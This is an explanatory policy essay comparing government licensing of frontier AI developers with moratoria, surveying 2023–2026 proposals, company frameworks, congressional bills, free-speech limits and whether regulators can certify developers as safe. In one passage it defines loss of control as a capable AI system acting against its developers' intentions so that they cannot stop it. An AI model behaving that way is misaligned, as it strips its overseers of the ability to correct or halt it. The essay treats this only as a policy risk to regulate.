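# Licensing Advanced AI Developers or Delaying AI for Everyone

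## Two ways to limit dangerous AI: licences and delays

Governments can limit the development of dangerous artificial intelligence through licensing or a moratorium. Licensing makes it illegal for a developer to build, release or use certain AI systems without permission from an authority. A moratorium stops a defined kind of development for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. The simplest moratorium is equal delay, which stops every developer, public and private, whereas licensing lets approved developers proceed.

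On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model could help security teams fix such flaws or help criminals exploit them. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

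No licensing law made Anthropic do this. If one had been in force, Anthropic would have had to apply for a licence before training the model or before releasing it, depending on the law. The licensing authority's staff would have tested how much the model helped an attacker, whether its safeguards held, and how well the company protected it from theft. They could then have refused the licence or granted it with conditions, such as releasing the model only to vetted security teams. A second company with an equally capable model could not have released it until it had satisfied the authority too.

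Under an equal delay for models of this strength, neither Anthropic nor a rival nor a government laboratory could lawfully have trained the model, so nobody would have needed to examine Anthropic's character or judge which companies deserved such a model. Nobody would have a machine for finding flaws like the one in OpenBSD, but that flaw might still be there for anyone to find. A moratorium on training that began on 8 April would not have affected Mythos Preview, which already existed.

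### Training, release and the frontier

To train a model, a developer starts with an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a computer alters them step by step until the model predicts its data well. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, compared the result to a phone's auto-complete on a much larger scale. Developers have since added much more training by trial and error on practical tasks, which is a large part of why current models can carry out long jobs on their own.

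Release comes later, when people outside the company can use the model. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, between training and release. A company that releases a model through its own servers keeps the weights, and can watch for abuse and switch the model off. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can copy them and they can't be recalled. A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover earlier problems, such as theft of the weights from the developer's computers, so some proposals start at training.

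A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest existing level of capability. The Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this makes the term a moving benchmark. GPT-4 was at the frontier in early 2023 but is now far below it, so a rule for "frontier models" covers different systems from year to year unless it sets a fixed level of capability.

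One way to decide which systems a rule covers is to set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which the rule applies. Developers can estimate this amount before training starts, and inspectors can count the chips used. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger. The Brookings Institution's *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* pointed out that new techniques might produce powerful AI from smaller systems or with less training. A capability threshold, which Altman proposed, tracks danger more closely, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it has been at least partly trained.

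Misuse is deliberate harm done with the help of AI, such as attacking a hospital's network or making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that a capable system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Concentration of power means that a company or government that controls the best systems gains power over everyone else that courts, voters and competitors can no longer take away. These concerns can conflict, because limiting the most capable models to a few people might reduce misuse but could also concentrate power.

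### What counts as a special right

A special right is a legal freedom to build, release or use advanced AI that some actors hold and the law denies to others. A company with more chips than others has an advantage but not a special right, because no law forbids its rivals to catch up. Anthropic's choice of partners in April did not create a special right either, since everybody else remained free to build an equal model and give it to whomever they liked.

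A licence gives its holder a special right to do what others may not, even if any applicant can get one by passing a test. Letting anyone apply makes this right easier to justify. Few people mind, for example, that only qualified surgeons may operate. A moratorium that exempts the armed forces also creates a special right, though it would not be called licensing.

The American government briefly made the right to use some AI models depend on nationality. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic complied by switching both off for all its customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that global access to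 Fable 5 returned about two weeks later.

Ten days before that directive, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It called for developers to voluntarily show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other "trusted partners", and it expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. But after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small preview, and did not release it broadly until the administration gave its approval in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this de facto licensing because developers wait for approval even though no law formally requires a licence. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion in June in *What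 Should Be Done* (2026).

The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the companies that had read it were large, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Seeing the rules early is strictly an advantage rather than a special right, but that difference shrinks when the government can stop a release.

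### May anyone build it, who may, and who decides

Arguments about all this tend to run three questions together. May anyone build this system? If so, who may? And who gets to decide?

The Center for American Progress and Anthropic both accept limits on AI but object to how the decision to impose them is made. The Center accepts that a government may need to block a dangerous model, but objects to a president doing so alone and in secret, without clear authority from Congress or guaranteed review by a court. Anthropic made a similar complaint in its June statement, while affirming that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair statutory process.

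The choice between licensing some developers and delaying all of them depends on a question that is close to factual, which is whether the danger lies mainly in the system or in whoever builds it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". If so, it makes sense to let careful developers continue and to stop careless ones, provided regulators can tell them apart. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter, starts from nearly the opposite premise, that nobody could reliably control the systems then in development, including their creators. On that view, no developer has the ability that a licence would certify. It may also be that careful developers reduce the risk but still leave it too high.

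Amodei's case against a stop also mixes the questions. People who want a stop say that nobody should build advanced AI for now. One of his reasons for disagreeing is that authoritarian states must not build it first, which is a claim about who may build it.

Equal delay also requires someone to set the threshold, check that developers respect it, and declare when the condition for lifting the moratorium has been met. This job is narrower than licensing because it involves judging the size or strength of a model, while a licensing authority must usually judge the company as well.

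### From the pause letter to December 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If labs would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to develop shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The proposed pause did not cover most AI work and exempted no named lab, so it was an early proposal close to equal delay.

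Governments imposed no moratorium. Brookings argued against one, saying among other things that no American agency had clear legal power to order it and that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. It also expected people to disagree at the end of the six months over whether to extend the moratorium, lift it, or replace it with something else.

On 16 May, not quite eight weeks after the letter, Altman suggested a different approach to a Senate subcommittee. The government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman's written testimony used the looser phrase "licensing or registration", which would also cover a system where developers tell the government what they are doing but don't have to wait for approval. At the same hearing,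 Christina Montgomery of IBM called for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules where the risk to people was greatest.

Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes the remark and concludes that the licensing idea was not ready. Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators* went further and argued that licensing might cause a pause by accident. Altman had named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a good analogy. But officials who approve a reactor that later fails get the blame, while nobody blames them if a good reactor never opens, so they become cautious and approvals slow down. This is a fair point about incentives, though it assumes that officials fear the public more than they fear the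 firms they license. Altman's own emphasis had shifted by May 2025, when, according to Fortune (2025), he returned to the Senate and stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down.

By December 2026 the companies were asking for rules again. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleading for strict limits on the same day. In November, Amodei had called for binding law that would slow frontier AI development without stopping it, an approach now called pacing. The big developers disagree about who should have the power to slow development. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic wanted an agency able to block a release, that Google preferred developers to certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision, and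 that Meta rejected any review before release. Critics call the requests self-serving. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that firms have steered towards their own interest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The critics' charge and the companies' warning may both be true, because a company can fear its own product and also like a rule that keeps rivals out. It is therefore more useful to examine what the rule would allow the company to do and forbid others from doing than to judge the company's motives.

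### Combining licences and delays

Licences and delays can be combined. After its letter calling for a pause, the Future of Life Institute wrote another with the youth group Encode Justice in October 2023, titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Policy Proposals*, published in November 2023, lists an AI pause first and a licensing regime second.

The simplest way to combine the two is to pause AI development first and use the time to set up the authority that will license it afterwards. Larsen (2023), in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, was not calling for a pause at the time, and thought one would be useful only if governments used it to set up rules that would reduce the risk once it ended. This at least answers Brookings's question about what happens when the six months run out.

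A rule can also depend on scale, banning training above some level of computation and requiring licences below it. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a global cap on the computing power used to train any one system, mandatory safety evaluations, and a multinational consortium to bring the most advanced AI under democratic oversight. If the consortium may train above the cap, it has a very large privilege that no other developer has.

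The distinction between licensing and a moratorium can blur. A licensing authority that approves nobody is in effect imposing a moratorium. A moratorium that lasts until developers can build the system safely may be either kind of rule, depending on whether the condition for lifting it is met once for everyone or by each developer separately. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatories, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. Meeting those conditions would lift the prohibition for everyone. If each developer instead had to show that its own system was safe, the first company to do so could build while the rest waited, as under a licensing system.

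## How a licensing regime for advanced AI would work

A legislature creating a licensing regime must decide who needs a licence, what the licence allows, what applicants must show to get one, who judges applications, and what happens if an application is refused. Many proposals that sound like licensing settle most of these points but don't include the power to refuse a licence.

### The parts of a licence

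The trigger determines who has to apply for a license. It can be the amount of computation used in training, the developer's size, the model's capabilities, or a combination of these. A trigger based on developer size spares small firms the paperwork, but it also exempts a small firm with a dangerous model.

The law must then specify what needs a licence. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately certifies the design of an aircraft, the airline that operates it and the pilot who flies it. For AI, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) identifies three stages at which a government could require a licence: setting up the chips, training the model and deploying it. If a government required all three, Microsoft, for example, would need a licence for the data centre where OpenAI trained ChatGPT. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another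 before customers could use it. A government could instead issue a single licence at the start, with conditions that last through deployment.

A regime could also license companies or users. A company licence would resemble a bank charter, with the authority examining the company's management and security but mostly leaving individual products alone. A user licence would limit who may have a model that the developer may lawfully supply. Anthropic imposed this kind of limit privately when it chose which security teams could use Mythos Preview.

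A licence required only for release would not cover the theft of a model's weights during training. Regulators could require a licence for training, but they would have to base their decision on the developer's plans and record.

Smith suggested three groups of conditions. Developers would train in secure facilities, with controls on who can access the weights and protection against disloyal staff. They would test for dangerous capabilities regularly during training and again before deployment. After deployment, they would monitor the model's inputs and outputs for signs of abuse. Smith also wanted developers to show that a model would behave safely before they could get a deployment licence, but conceded that the science of testing models was in its infancy.

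A licensing law requires a company to prove that its product meets the rules before selling it, whereas most laws let the company sell until somebody proves that the product breaks a rule. The company can't sell while it waits for an official to decide, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal for as long as it lasts. This is the main reason that people who fear a catastrophe support licensing and that people who worry about slow officials object to it.

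Smith considered three options for where to put an American licensing authority. The Commerce Department has experience with chip exports and houses the government's AI testers, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Energy Department has the national laboratories and knows how to handle nuclear secrets. The third option is for Congress to create a new agency. Private firms could do some of the testing, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do this testing at first because there is no market of independent private assessors yet.

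An American agency that refuses a licence must give its reasons, and the applicant can normally challenge them in court. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires the agency to warn a licence holder in writing and allow time to comply before revoking the licence, unless the holder broke the rules wilfully or public safety requires faster action. Revocation can work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it does very little once the company has published the weights, so the agency's only real chance to stop an open model is before the weights are released.

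### Registration, disclosure, audits and liability

Under a licensing law, a company that finishes a model can't sell it until the government approves, and the government may refuse. A registration law, by contrast, only requires the company to give the government its name and some facts about the model. A disclosure law requires it to publish its safety plans and test results. An audit law requires it to let outsiders check whether it follows those plans, and a liability law requires it to pay if the model later hurts someone. The company can comply with all four of these laws and still sell the model the day after finishing it.

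California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act belong with the first group. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York has already opened registration for large developers. Neither law requires developers to get the state's consent before training or releasing a model.

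A law can forbid dangerous releases without requiring a licence. In 2024, California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, that would have forbidden developers to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state could have sued if it disagreed. The governor vetoed the bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones close to what companies already did became law.

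Liability is the cheapest of these tools to run because officials don't have to examine anything in advance. It works less well for very large harms such as a pandemic, because a bankrupt company could not pay for the damage and payment would not undo it. Registration and audits are more useful as supports for a licence. Registration, for example, lets the authority know which developers exist, so it can notice when one has failed to apply.

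### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

Academic work on licensing frontier models took shape soon after Altman's testimony. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and many colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a paper on the subject. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot easily prevent misuse after deployment, and models spread. Its plan began with safety standards, and with registration and reporting so that governments could see what developers were doing. To enforce the standards, it considered giving a supervisor power to punish violations and requiring licences to deploy or develop the riskiest models. Requiring a licence for development was the more demanding option, since it could stop a company from making a model as well as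 from selling it.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing in Congress that September in a short framework for a law. Companies would need a licence from an independent body to develop general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or to develop AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before deployment, govern its data properly and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The proposal covered much more than frontier models, since even a weak facial recognition system might need a licence.

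*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) described the procedure much more exactly, but only for the largest AI projects. Salvador called it approval regulation and based it on the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration. A developer would first need approval for a large training run. If the authority agreed, the developer would train the model and run experiments on it, and would then need a second approval to deploy it. Monitoring would continue after deployment. Salvador acknowledged difficulties, including stopping developers from deploying without approval, defining exactly what makes a model ready, and sparing clearly safe models the whole process.

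The Future of Life Institute, despite its letter calling for a pause, has supported tiered licensing, in which more powerful systems face stricter requirements. Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, proposed a version in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Weak systems would face few rules. Developers of stronger systems would have to register, and developers of still stronger ones would need a safety plan approved in advance. Aguirre wanted to prohibit systems that combined great autonomy, generality and intelligence, which would make the top tier close to a moratorium.

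In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Energy Department would have to start testing advanced systems within 90 days, and nobody could deploy a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part in the programme and handing over what the department asked for. This comes close to licensing, but the bill sets no pass mark, so the department could not block a system that did badly in testing if its developer had cooperated.

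### OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks of June 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law that would put new duties on frontier developers. The plans differ over whether the government could stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, once it has the staff and equipment, test the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would assess what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It would recommend improvements but have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

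OpenAI argues that testing should not hold up gradual releases and that no single institution should be the only gatekeeper. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, objected that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission has little control over releases. Without that power, the regime amounts to a well-funded government testing team and a duty to publish its findings. Khan accepted the value of not letting a single censor control releases, but thought the deadline rule was a serious weakness because it removes the check just when CAISI has too much work. A limited extension, perhaps of a few weeks, would be better than an automatic release and would still prevent the testers from delaying forever.

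Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would impose duties only on developers who meet two criteria. Their models must take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and they must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria every year. The framework covers biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse.

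Developers would publish a safety framework, a report with each significant new model, and a wider risk report at least every six months. They would have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted documents and publish a review of them. The agency could act if a developer failed to produce the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access, or if the assessments showed a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

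Anthropic presents this as a set of options and adds possible limits on the agency. The agency might have to sue in court to obtain these remedies, with temporary measures for emergencies. It might also be allowed to act only on the violations listed above, not on its own view of how dangerous a model is. This second limit would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes, but it would also leave the agency unable to act on a danger that its own experts found and the evaluator had missed.

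In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the framework, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted unsafe releases "blocked or reversed". Anthropic's framework is less strict than aircraft certification. An aircraft maker cannot deliver a new airliner until the FAA has certified the design. Under the framework, a developer that had met its reporting requirements could release a model without approval, even if the evaluator had not finished assessing it. The government would have substantial power to stop releases, but developers would not need a licence.

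If a new model gave real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus, CAISI would probably discover this before release under OpenAI's plan, provided it met its deadline. But the company could publish the finding, disagree with it and release the model anyway. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could have the model restricted, but perhaps only after customers had used it for months. Licensing would require a test before release and the power to act on the result.

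### The bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI's blueprint came out, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. Those that failed to do so could face fines and court orders. The draft creates no licence, because a developer that met these duties would not need permission to train or release a model.

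The 269-page draft would also stop states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but thought the ban on state regulation would make it do more harm than good.

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1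 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending, would have to retain an independent verification organisation to assess its safety continuously.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the organisations that verify AI models, rather than the developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing models. A Commerce official would revoke the licence if the plan proved misleading, if the organisation's methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out too dangerous, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. This gives inspectors a strong reason to be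 strict. Under the bill, a model is too dangerous if its expected benefits don't outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

The government could still stop a developer in an emergency. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes orders by which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order,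 and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds by other means. Fines for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

A licence keeps a model off the market until the developer satisfies the authority. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model stays on the market unless the Secretary finds an emergency and issues one of these orders, and the restriction expires unless the Secretary acts again. The bill also lets officials raise the computation threshold, but they could not lower it to cover dangerous models as training came to need less computation.

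The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same week, takes a similar approach. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would authorize the Department of Homeland Security to order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger power, which would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would grant this power and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. This would be a licence only if developers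 had to wait for a decision before each release. The senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. The same month, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Three developers under the same rules

A hypothetical regime modelled loosely on Salvador's illustrates how licensing might affect different applicants. Any training run above 10²⁶ operations needs a licence, and so does the release of the resulting model. Each application costs $10 million to prepare, and the authority takes 60 days to decide it.

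A large incumbent that earns $30 billion a year from AI already has a security department and a team that tests for dangerous capabilities, so most of the application consists of documents it would have written anyway. The $10 million is about three hours' revenue. The company can sell its current model while it prepares its next application, so the wait may be inconvenient but will not threaten its business.

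A newcomer has raised $4 billion and has almost nothing to sell yet. It spends $5 million a day on staff and chips. If it can't use the two 60-day waits productively, they cost it $600 million, or 15 percent of what it has raised. It must also hire a safety team before it knows whether its model will be any good. It may be just as careful as the incumbent, but it has less to show the authority because it has never released anything.

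The university group downloads a model that a company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and published, then adjusts it for chemistry research at a cost of $50,000. If the authority counts the original training, the group has to file an application costing $10 million to release its work and answer questions about training data it has never seen. If the authority counts only the adjustment, the group is free to publish, but so is anyone who spends the same $50,000 removing the model's safeguards. I don't think any threshold solves this problem.

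The 2026 proposals would treat the same three developers differently. Anthropic's framework would cover the incumbent and the newcomer, which spends more than $1 billion a year on research, but its financial test would exempt the university. Under the FRONTIER Act, the incumbent would need a licensed verifier, while the newcomer would not even need an audit until its revenue over three years passed $50 million, however capable its model was. The university might fall in the same tier as the newcomer because the bill counts the original training as well as later adjustments. OpenAI's plan would apply based on capability but gives no threshold figure. Khan warned that it could act as a tollbooth for a startup approaching the frontier, depending on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

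### What the Constitution allows

An American agency would need clear authority from Congress to license AI developers. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak plainly when it gives an agency power over matters of vast economic and political importance, so an agency could not safely rely on an old statute about something else. It is harder to say whether the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would limit a licence that Congress had clearly authorised.

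American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until an official approves. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner was convicted of showing a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a censor must either approve a film within a short fixed time or go to court, where the censor must bear the burden of proof and get a prompt decision. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the court rejected a permit system for newspaper racks because it gave the mayor too much discretion.

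These rules matter only if licensing a model counts as licensing speech. The nearest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s, when he was a graduate student in mathematics. The government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules before the judges issued a new decision.

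The Bernstein panel's reasoning is hard to apply to AI because nobody reads billions of model weights the way programmers read source code to learn from each other. The panel also left open whether a program's machine-readable form deserved the same protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government defending an AI licence would similarly argue that it was regulating a machine that can break into computers, even if the machine also produces speech.

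Developers would reply that a language model mostly produces words and that they make many choices about what those words should be. Courts haven't settled this. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

The strength of the free-speech objection probably depends on what the government licenses. A licence to run a very large number of chips looks most like ordinary regulation of conduct, though a developer could argue that training a model, like using a printing press, is a necessary step towards speech. A licence to publish weights is more open to challenge, particularly when it applies to researchers who publish them for others to study. A rule that depended on the information in a model's answers would be even more open to challenge. The FRONTIER Act seems to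 have been written with this danger in mind, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form.

If courts treated releasing a model as speech, *Freedman* would give developers a strong argument against any licence that officials could delay indefinitely. A licence with a deadline, after which the developer could release the model, would be much easier to defend, although Khan criticised that feature of OpenAI's plan. Congress could instead require the authority to go to court before the deadline and prove that the model is dangerous. The government could still stop a release, but the burden of proof would move from the developer back to the government, which would remove much of the difference between a licence and ordinary law.

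## Whether a developer can be certified as safe

Licensing makes the world safer only if the authority can pick out developers who are safe, or at least safer than those it turns away. People who defend it usually have in mind a safe actor, meaning a developer careful and trustworthy enough to do what the law forbids to others. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI anyway.
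2. Some developers take more care than others.
3. An authority can tell the careful developers from the careless ones.
4. Careful developers stay careful once they have a licence.
5. So a law that restricts development to careful developers lowers the total risk.

Anthropic has publicly argued for parts of this. It hasn't asked for a law reserving frontier development for companies like itself, and its June framework doesn't go as far as requiring a licence.

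### Whether powerful AI is coming anyway

Anthropic calls its existence a "calculated bet". In a passage that Frazier (2026) quotes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, the company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety. This argument is strong when a company is deciding whether to take part. If Anthropic closed, its customers and many of its researchers would go to rivals, and the world would lose whatever extra care Anthropic takes.

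A government that can stop seven developers out of ten can probably stop the other three too, with the same inspectors and the same records of who owns the chips. So if a licensing law works within one country, powerful AI is not inevitable there. That leaves developers abroad. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global system for temporarily suspending frontier development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) describes that condition as widely seen as nearly impossible to meet. By November Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Whether AI is coming anyway depends partly on what governments decide, so people asking governments to stop it needn't accept that it is inevitable.

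The premise can also distort how an authority measures risk. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add given that other companies' models exist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes having both. If ten developers are about to build equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own adds little to the danger, so a licensing authority that looked only at marginal risk would license all ten.

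### How much developers differ in care

The best public comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, which grades nine companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced systems. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 edition with a C+ (2.66). Three companies failed: xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the failures came from the United States, China and Europe. A developer's home country is therefore a poor guide to how careful it is.

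The gap between 2.66 and 0.33 is large, but the graders worked from public data and what the companies told them, so the index measures policies and disclosure better than it measures safety. Mistral also objected that the index penalises open-source developers. It told Axios that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is also a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A licensing authority that adopted the institute's criteria would have to decide whether publishing a model's weights is careless or just a different way of working.

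Being more careful than other developers may also not be enough. No company got an A in any category. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, the leading candidate for a licence doesn't yet have the ability that the licence would certify.

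How dangerous a developer is also depends on how capable its models are. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. This is compatible with its C+, because a careful developer with the most capable model in the world may be more dangerous than a sloppy one whose model is two years behind. An authority that ranked applicants by care alone would license the companies best able to build something they can't control.

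### The Race to the Top

Amodei answers that a careful developer at the frontier makes the others more careful. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Such a company can publish safety methods for others to adopt, and analyses of its own risks that teach the public what to ask of every developer. It also attracts staff who care about safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates have mentioned it.

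This is plausible, and it would explain why so many labs now publish frameworks for dangerous capabilities. An Anthropic spokesperson said in September that the company was the first to do so, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. But most of the evidence about recruits is Amodei's own account, and a company can copy a practice without becoming much safer. Amodei also concedes that the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

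The Race to the Top supports having a careful company at the frontier, but it gives little reason to forbid everyone else to build. It works by influencing less careful companies, which a licensing law would already have shut out. Licensing could, however, make the leader's better practices conditions of every licence. The authority would then need to know which practices reduce risk, not just which ones the leader follows.

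### Telling the careful from the careless

Regulators usually learn whom to trust from experience, but catastrophic accidents are too rare for them to learn much this way. If a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of such an accident each year and a careless one has a 2 percent chance, their chances of getting through ten years without one are about 90 percent and 82 percent. An official who initially considers a developer equally likely to be either kind should, after ten years without an accident, be only about 52.5 percent confident that it is the careful kind.

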